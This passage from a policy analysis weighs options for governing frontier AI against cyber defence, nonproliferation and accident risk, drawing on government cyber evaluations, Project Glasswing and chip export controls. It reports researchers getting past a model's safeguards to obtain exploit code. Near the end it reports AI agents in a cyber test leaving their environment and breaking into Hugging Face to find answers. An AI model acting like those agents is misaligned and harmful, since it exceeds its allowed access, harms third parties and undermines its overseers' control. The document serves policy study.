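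Anthropic hopes AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, because developers can use it to remove flaws before they release a program. That is plausible for a browser that updates itself, but much less so for a water plant with a twenty-year-old controller that nobody can update.

### What the British tests measured

The best public measurements of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. One of its two kinds of test used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

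The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial equipment simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a firm ranking, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

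The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. But the institute timed human experts on only about a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do.

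The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show a danger to small, poorly defended organisations but do not establish whether a model could defeat a well-staffed security team. Ordinary precautions such as prompt updates, strict access controls and good logs are worth paying for under all six options.

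### How defenders used their head start

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access in April to look for flaws in important software, and in June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In October it replaced the programme with three tiers of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a tier for defensive work, one for authorised break-in tests, and one with the fewest restrictions for organisations that test, for example, power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the last tier. OpenAI has also restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, but there is a fuller record of what defenders did with early access through Glasswing.

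The length of their lead depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead. That suggests a gap of four or five months between the two models, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI could not establish a large gain over earlier models in finding flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

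The lead was not exclusive either. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports that a group of hobbyists on the chat service Discord reached the restricted model through a supplier's system by guessing the model's web address.

Organisations that own their code seem to have used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model in a previous version. By Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

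Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By late May its maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes in early September, with 2,096 reported flaws still waiting. By 2 November the ledger listed only 15 more fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

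The 217 fixes amount to about 4% of the 5,276 distinct flaws that the ledger lists as valid. Critics prefer to compare them with all 37,966 flaws that Anthropic says it has found, which gives 0.6%, but most of those were unconfirmed and some were duplicates. Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. Even so, 4% after seven months is poor. The quality of the reports may be part of the reason. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

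Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. His complaint still applies to the partners' results, which are also the most favourable.

How many flaws get fixed may depend more on who owns the code than on which model is used. By Anthropic's figures, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is almost ten times the number recorded in the ledger for open source in seven months, though the flaws may have been easier. A government that wants more from the next head start should pay people to check reports and write fixes for shared software.

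### What limits cost defenders, and what exemptions cost the limits

The June order shows how a limit on access can hurt defenders. More than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries asked the US government to lift it. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for approved American agencies and Glasswing participants, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable 5 returned the next day with stronger safeguards. An exemption written in advance could have let defenders keep their access for most of that time.

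A limit on training new models hinders defenders less than it first appears, because they already have more reported software flaws than they can fix. A pause in new models could let repairs catch up while attackers' tools improve more slowly. The draft halt also allows people to keep using existing models. The limit would hurt defenders much more if a rival cheated, since the rival's attackers would gain abilities that defenders in compliant states had never seen. Defenders might also need new models for threats outside software.

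Exemptions can reduce these costs in three ways, from the safest to the riskiest:

- Vetted defenders keep access to existing models when a government restricts everyone else.
- Developers may adapt existing models to write and test fixes, within a fixed amount of computing power.
- A state may train a new model above the limit if it is for defence.

An exemption for new defensive training would undo most of a cap or halt, because any party could call its next large run defensive. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and inspectors can't verify which use its owner intends.

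Exemptions for access weaken a limit more gradually. If each of 200 approved organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. If better security cut each organisation's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak would fall to 18%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, and at that scale some leaks are practically certain. A developer can revoke leaked access to a model on its own servers, so exemptions should grant only that kind of access, not a copy of the model.

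### Riding out

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many choices as possible afterwards. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that the adversary has less reason to try aggression. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or restrict its pace.

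*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique posted on a blog, lists the measures in more detail. They include hardened and dispersed infrastructure, spare capacity and protection for key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses. According to the critique, the strategy rejects large preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because they could start a catastrophic war.

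Riding out depends on fewer conditions than a national project, which works only if America reaches AGI first and keeps its lead. But it still requires the benefits of AGI to spread slowly enough for a prepared state to adapt. According to the critique, this is the weakest point. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, a state could survive every attack and still become irrelevant.

The critique also finds a contradiction in the plans for intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect a new agency to spot dangerous applications in time. Some applications should be easier to spot than progress towards AGI, because a new kind of drone has to appear in tests and exercises, while a model can improve unseen inside a data centre. But a cyber weapon may not appear until someone uses it.

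The claim that the strategy is relatively cheap also needs qualification. Fixing software and backing up services would be worthwhile even if AGI never arrived, but dispersing data centres can make computing less efficient and take engineers away from development. A government could adopt the first two measures fully and disperse data centres selectively.

An exercise about a worldwide attack by AI agents gives some support for preparing early. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis.

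### Can resilience win a race, or only survive one?

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by RAND, makes a more ambitious case for resilience. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, so the long-run winner will be the country that benefits most from AI after subtracting the damage from accidents. A country that reaches advanced AI later could overtake the leader if it managed accidents slightly better. The American and Chinese strategies he reviews both mention risk, but neither treats managing it as a source of national advantage.

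Suppose that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader loses 90 of that to accidents, leaving 10. A follower starts two years later but loses 5% less to accidents, so it keeps 14.5 a year. Its total overtakes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader lost only 20 a year to accidents, a follower with the same 5% advantage wouldn't catch up until 162 years after the leader began. Resilience can therefore help a follower overtake the leader soon only if accidents consume most of the benefit or the follower is much better at handling them. The calculation assumes that the leader doesn't use its lead to hold the follower back, but governments in second place fear this most.

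Another weakness of resilience is that it does not slow AI development. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold during a three-year programme to strengthen the power grid. The AI Security Institute warns against treating its trend as a forecast, but even a much slower trend would change the threat before the work was finished. Defences designed against a particular method of attack would become outdated sooner than offline backups, manual controls and spare equipment, which limit the damage however the attacker gets in.

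Resilience can still be a good choice despite this objection, but riding out works better alongside some restraint on development, which Frelinger and Mueller leave out. Slower progress would give the repairs time to take effect.

### Rating the six options

These ratings are for the two leading states. The three middle columns show each option as its supporters expect it to work.

| Option | Develop | Use for defence | Absorb a blow | Overall, if it works | With ordinary delay, error and cheating | Confidence |
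|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Medium |
| National project | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Medium |
| Threatened sabotage | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Low |
| Controls on spread | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Medium |
| Verified limits (as a halt) | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Low |
| Riding out | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Medium |

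Current rules let companies build freely and choose which defenders get early access. Glasswing shows that this can work, but the accord provides no money for the repairs that follow.

A national project does better on this criterion than on stability. A government that owns the best model can use it on its own networks without asking a company. But a national project also concentrates the state's AI capability, so one successful attack could destroy much of what the state had built.

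Threatened sabotage gets its lowest rating on a state's ability to withstand an attack, because *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for large data centres to remain vulnerable. If hospitals and banks run on these data centres, a strike meant to stop a bid for dominance would also interrupt their services.

Controls on spread restrict other countries more than the country that imposes them, so they rate "good" if the exemptions for defenders work. The rating drops to "fair" because the June order also took the models away from Americans.

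A halt gives up more development than any other option. Its rating for defence depends on whether repairs would catch up during the pause, which nobody has tested. A joint project would rate higher for its members because they could develop a shared defensive model.

Riding out is the only option that rates well on all three capacities. Its second rating is no higher than "fair" because repairs to open-source software have been slow, which suggests that governments would fall behind schedule too.

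### The same options seen by allies and smaller states

Most countries don't have a frontier developer, so access to models developed by others matters more to them than the freedom to develop their own. In late April, Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access to the Mythos model, according to The Next Web. It argued that European banks could not otherwise test themselves against an attacker who had such a model.

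The June order then confirmed a fear that Washington could cut allies off at will, a power Nolan (2026) calls a "kill switch" in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Access was restored, but the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that decisions made this way will lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. An opinion piece in UN Today objects instead that a private company made the original choice without a mandate from any government.

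A national project and controls on spread therefore rate "poor" for an ally without guaranteed access, even where they rate "good" for the United States. Verified limits could rate higher for a small state than for the leaders, because a small state would give up little development and a treaty could guarantee its access to defensive tools. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing might give the small state no guarantees.

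Smaller states benefit from some of the leaders' defensive work. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in Estonia and Ghana get the update too. But nobody at Mozilla will check a national tax system or a hospital's locally written software. Jackson also points out that latecomers can learn from others' mistakes and avoid the enormous cost of the race, though in his worst scenarios they suffer from other countries' accidents and benefit little.

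Riding out is thus the most practical option for most of these countries, if they choose measures they can afford and maintain. They could also reduce their dependence, for example by sharing a team to repair common software or negotiating a notice period before a supplier cuts off access. Britain has gone further by building an institute that tests leading models before release, so its government learns from its own staff what the models can do.

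## Judge whether the option slows the spread of dangerous capabilities

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get an equally capable model. An option does well on nonproliferation if it delays that point and if outsiders rarely manage to steal or smuggle what it restricts. Capabilities can spread when a state buys ten thousand chips, a company hires a rival's researcher or a small group downloads a finished model, and preventing each of these takes a different control.

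### What spreads, and to whom

Four things can spread: chips, model weights, methods for building models, and access to a model that runs on someone else's servers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's design they make up the working model.

| What spreads | To whom | Main control | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rival states | Export licences | Smuggling, domestic production |
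| | Foreign firms | Licences that depend on where the parent company is based | Renting chips in a third country |
| | Small groups | Customer checks by cloud companies | Front companies, many small rentals |
| Model weights | Rival states | Security against espionage | Insiders, hacking |
| | Foreign firms | Secrecy and contracts | Building on an open-weight model |
| | Small groups | Not publishing the weights | Downloading another developer's model |
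| Methods | Rival states | Secrecy, security clearances | Spying, independent discovery |
| | Foreign firms | Trade-secret law | Hiring staff, reading papers |
| | Small groups | Selective publication | Public papers and code |
| Access | Rival states | Blocks by country | Intermediaries |
| | Foreign firms | Identity checks, limits on mass queries | Many accounts, used to copy the model's answers |
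| | Small groups | Safeguards that refuse dangerous requests | Tricking the safeguards, borrowed accounts |

*Superintelligence Strategy* groups its controls under three headings. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, for example with chips that report their location. Information security protects model weights. AI security means safeguards against misuse, which the paper compares to screening DNA orders for known pathogens. None of the three does much to limit the spread of methods through papers and people.

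Developers can withdraw access to a hosted model in minutes, but they can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so an analyst should treat publishing weights as irreversible. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns, in an assessment published by NIST (2026), that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

Theft has the same result, except that fewer people benefit at first. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists insider threats and the productivity lost to security measures among the problems that have no permanent solution. Even a chip control that works perfectly can therefore fail to keep a frontier model from a rival if the model is easy to steal from the laboratory.

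### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, measured on its index of general capability. Its previous estimate was three months, so the overall gap has widened slightly.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed on cyber tasks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

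The estimated gap between open models and the frontier depends on the test. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and put it level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In May it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax. Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private tests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which is closer to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But some private testers may have used hosting companies that run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger on private tests.

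The gap also varies around the average. It is widest just after a leading laboratory makes a large advance, which is when defenders most need time. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks when British and American testers examined it in July, even though Moonshot had only just released it.

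Four to eight months is a reasonable working estimate of how long well-funded companies take to catch up in general capability and publish the result, which everyone else gets the same day.

### How long would a small actor need on its own?

An actor that can't download, steal or rent a model has to train one. Suppose it has one thousandth of the leader's computing power, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. It can match the leader's present model after

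ln(1000) / ln(g) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to reach the leader's present level | Years added by cutting the actor's compute another tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Scher and colleagues used the first rate for their draft treaty. The faster rates are worth testing because nobody can measure the gain precisely, and because a follower who learns from the leader's published work may improve faster than the leader did. A chip control that cuts an actor's computing power tenfold delays that actor by about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

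The model leaves out several things that would shorten the wait. It holds the actor's computing power fixed, but if that power doubled each year while methods improved threefold, the actor would gain sixfold a year and catch up in 3.9 years instead of 6.3. It also omits distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this with its models.

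Other omissions, by contrast, make the formula overstate how fast capabilities spread. It assumes that the actor learns every new method as soon as it appears, that each method works as well on a small run as on a large one, and that a lack of skilled staff or good data is no obstacle. It also covers only training, although an actor with few chips could run only a few copies of the finished model.

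More importantly, the calculation describes a situation that rarely occurs. At the slowest rate, a small group would need 6.3 years to train today's leading model, but it could probably download one of similar ability within a year. Restrictions on chips delay a small group mainly by slowing the companies whose models it would download, because the group's own lack of chips hardly matters once those companies publish them.

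### Four years of chip controls

The United States has tested one form of nonproliferation, export controls, on a large scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, extending them to chips delivered to third countries for companies headquartered in China (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

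The ban on selling the chips to Chinese companies didn't expressly mention renting, so a Chinese company could apparently still pay to use chips in a data centre elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

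US policy also changed repeatedly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide and placed controls on model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

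BIS finally dealt with rented computing power in its rule on overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for chips bound for any centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

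The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 750 of them can do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A company that stayed just under the limit would need roughly two years to train a model like GPT-4. The limit would prevent frontier training at a single site but leave plenty of computing power for fine-tuning or running finished models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are counted together if they share work, so enforcing the limit requires someone to detect the sharing.

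Smuggling is harder to judge because most of the evidence is accusations. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips rather than smuggled them.

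The controls probably delayed Chinese companies and raised their expenses, since they would hardly have gone to such trouble to rent chips abroad if they could easily get them at home. But nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced with free access to chips, so a lag of several months doesn't show whether the controls worked well or barely worked. The clearest failure is that Washington left a known gap open for three years. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited the rentals all along, an interpretation that many of the companies selling them probably did not expect.

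These controls also affect people they were not designed to target. The leading open-weight models in the British and American tests come from Chinese companies, so slowing those companies means small groups everywhere must wait longer to download more capable models. This helps nonproliferation, but denying chips to China also gives Beijing a reason to race.

### The order against Fable 5

The June order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an attempt to control access to a model instead of hardware. Both are versions of the same model, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for vetted defenders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter that imposed a licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic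 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

He gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

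If those results are right, the order against Fable 5 kept very little from anyone, because foreigners could get the same help from models it didn't cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A government that has just learned of a weakness in such a model's safeguards has good reason to act before it knows how serious the weakness is.

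The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, wherever they are. It also notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes a similar view, because a user sees the model's answer but never its weights or code. Users could copy much of the model through distillation, but they can also reverse engineer ordinary software, and the regulations still don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an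 export.

Members of Congress asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the required process, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with staff in Canada sued.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That is four days earlier than the German Marshall Fund's account suggests. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the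 government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The order therefore worked better for putting pressure on Anthropic than for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

In response to the episode, Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. Its first measure is how much more a bypass lets the user do than widely available tools already allow. An analyst can apply the same comparison to any control on spread, because restricting a model achieves little if an unrestricted model can do the same thing.

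Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set in law. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights. The legal case for controlling weights is stronger because handing them over transfers the technology itself. With that rule gone, a future order against a particular model would face many of the same legal objections.

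### Is nuclear nonproliferation the right model?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that the number stayed low because most countries decided the bomb was not worth having, even though many could have built one.

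Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, in return for help with civil nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. The treaty was weak at first, and several countries with active weapons programmes refused to join. After India tested a device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on which goods required inspection, and the superpowers pressed their allies to give up nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules for AI are no reason to despair, and that AI is probably best controlled through computing power.

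*Superintelligence Strategy* adopts this model. It treats AI chips like uranium and argues that rival powers share an interest in keeping the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation while they were enemies, so the United States and China might do the same with AI.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has few uses. Second, AI has no scarce input like plutonium, since people smuggle chips, China may learn to make its own, and anyone can copy software and methods indefinitely. Third, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The commentary argues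 instead for standards bodies and sector regulators, such as those for aviation and medicine.

The point about copying is the strongest. It also shows a weakness in the comparison with nuclear treaties, which worked on governments that could be offered protection or threatened with sanctions. Terrorist groups don't want civil technology or a place in negotiations. The scarcity of nuclear material was the main thing that stopped them from building a bomb, and a published model isn't scarce because anyone can copy it.

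If a state's advantage depends on having better AI than its rival, delaying the rival by a year is useful throughout that year, so the barrier need not be permanent. Misuse, however, may have thresholds. A group that wants to break into a water company needs a model good enough for that job and gains nothing from further advances at the frontier, so even an old model can be dangerous in its hands.

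The nuclear model is therefore most useful for relations between states. Countries that accept chip controls or give up frontier training will want guaranteed access to AI in return, but nobody has offered the five countries in the November rule anything comparable to the nuclear treaty's help with civil technology. The nuclear model is less useful against small groups, where the practical aim is to delay publication and strengthen defences in the meantime.

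### What delay buys

AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give a country a window of time and says the policy question is how to use it. If defenders need 24 months to prepare for a new capability and it reaches everyone after five, they are exposed for 19 months. Delaying its spread to 11 months cuts the exposure to 13 months, almost a third less, even though the capability still reaches everyone.

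Slowing the spread of a capability helps only if defenders use the extra time, and repairs to open-source software have been slow so far. If they stay this slow, a few extra months of secrecy will change little. AISI warned that the shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models on cyber tasks leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

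Delay also helps in ways that don't depend on repairs. Testers can learn what a model does before its weights are released, which can't be undone. Police and cloud companies can learn what misuse looks like while the developer can still see requests and close accounts. But delay also keeps useful tools from people who would do no harm with them, including researchers in countries without a frontier developer.

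### How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Cyber capability spreads with the model because the whole attack is software. Biology also requires materials, equipment and skilled hands.

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, published by the research group Active Site in 2026, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the results were pooled, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the other group, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may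 have helped considerably or slightly hindered.

The trial counts against the claim that last year's chatbots enabled novices to make weapons, but its limits are just as important. Only about nine people finished, too few to detect a moderate effect. It didn't test people who already had some training and may know better what to ask. It also used models that are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with 2026 models. An analyst should therefore record the risk from current models as unknown rather than small.

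Given this uncertainty, the safest controls work regardless of what the models can do. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence and customer, which protects equally against novices using AI and trained biologists working without it. Withholding model weights is also reasonable, because nobody could reverse their release if a later trial showed a large effect.

### Rating the six options

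The ratings apply both tests, delay and resistance to theft or smuggling.

| Option | If it works as supporters expect | With ordinary delay, error and cheating | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Fair | Poor | Medium | Some developers vet users; others publish weights |
| National project | Good | Fair | Low | Better security, but only over its own models |
| Threatened sabotage | Fair | Poor | Low | Deters states, not small groups |
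| Controls on spread | Good | Fair | Medium | Delay of months to years, with leaks |
| Verified limits (as a halt) | Good | Fair | Low | Fewer new capabilities to spread |
| Riding out | Poor | Poor | Medium | No attempt to slow spread |

Current rules depend on each developer's choice. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most dangerous cyber functions, but the White House accord doesn't bind the Chinese companies whose open-weight models follow a few months later.

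A national project could protect model weights better than private companies do, and it would have no commercial reason to publish them. But it could not make foreign developers do the same. If the project provoked a rival country into building faster, and companies there kept publishing their models, it could speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities that it was meant to prevent.

The threat of sabotage might delay a dangerous capability by stopping the project that would have produced it first. But terrorists have no large data centre to threaten, and spies who enter a laboratory to prepare sabotage are also well placed to copy its models' weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore pair deterrence with nonproliferation, but an analyst should credit the benefits of nonproliferation to controls on spread and not count them again under deterrence.

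Controls on spread should be rated "good" only if they cover chips, rented computing power and model weights together, because buyers who are blocked from one route turn to another. The four-year record of chip controls justifies the lower rating of "fair". A government can do better by closing gaps sooner and by checking, before each restriction, whether another model already does the same thing.

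Unlike the other options, a halt prevents the creation of new dangerous capabilities, so there is less to steal or publish. But people would still use models they had already downloaded, and better methods would gradually let smaller actors reproduce frontier capabilities. An actor that cheated with a secret project would be one more holder of a dangerous capability, though it would have good reason not to publish its weights, so the lower rating is "fair". A joint project would do slightly worse than a halt because it would create capabilities that someone could steal.

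Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of riding out rates poorly here because it is not meant to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. It reduces the damage when capabilities spread, but that benefit already counts towards the capacity to defend. The strategy combines well with controls on spread, which allow time to build the defences.

The speed of progress affects some ratings more than others. If methods improve threefold a year, limits on chips can keep a small actor years behind, as long as nobody publishes a suitable model. If they improve sixtyfold a year, even a thousandfold disadvantage lasts less than two years, and both a halt and controls on spread would drop to "fair" unless they also restricted research and publication. Securing model weights and screening DNA orders would keep their value at either speed, and a government can begin both without a rival's agreement.

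## Judge whether the option controls accidents and loss of control

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was lawfully running broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen or smuggled the models, and OpenAI never planned to release the one that did most of the damage, so even perfect controls on the spread of models would not have prevented the break-in. Risk control deals with what can go wrong when frontier AI is in the hands of those who lawfully have it, whereas nonproliferation deals with who gets it. The worst case is loss of control, which a UN scientific panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

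### Where an option can act

An option can reduce this danger at five points:

- pace: how many risky training runs and tests take place, and how quickly
- testing before use: whether developers find a dangerous tendency in time
- security: whether barriers hold when a model tries to get past them
- power to stop: whether somebody notices and can shut the system down
- learning: whether one incident makes the next less likely

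A rough formula for the expected number of serious incidents a year is

N × t × b × s

where N is the number of risky runs, t the chance that a run involves a dangerous tendency that testing missed, b the chance that the model gets past the barriers, and s the chance that nobody stops it in time. In a made-up example with 200 runs, t and b at 10% and s at 50%, the answer is one incident a year. Halving any of the four halves the total. Learning lowers t, b and s for the following year, if there is time to apply the lessons.

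The three chances can also rise together, because a more capable model may be better at hiding a tendency, getting past barriers and acting before anyone responds. If each rises by half, incidents increase from one a year to about 3.4. An option that reduces only one of these chances can therefore still leave more incidents overall.

### What failed in July

The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents got onto the internet and looked for the answers in other companies' systems, though a few refused to take part. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

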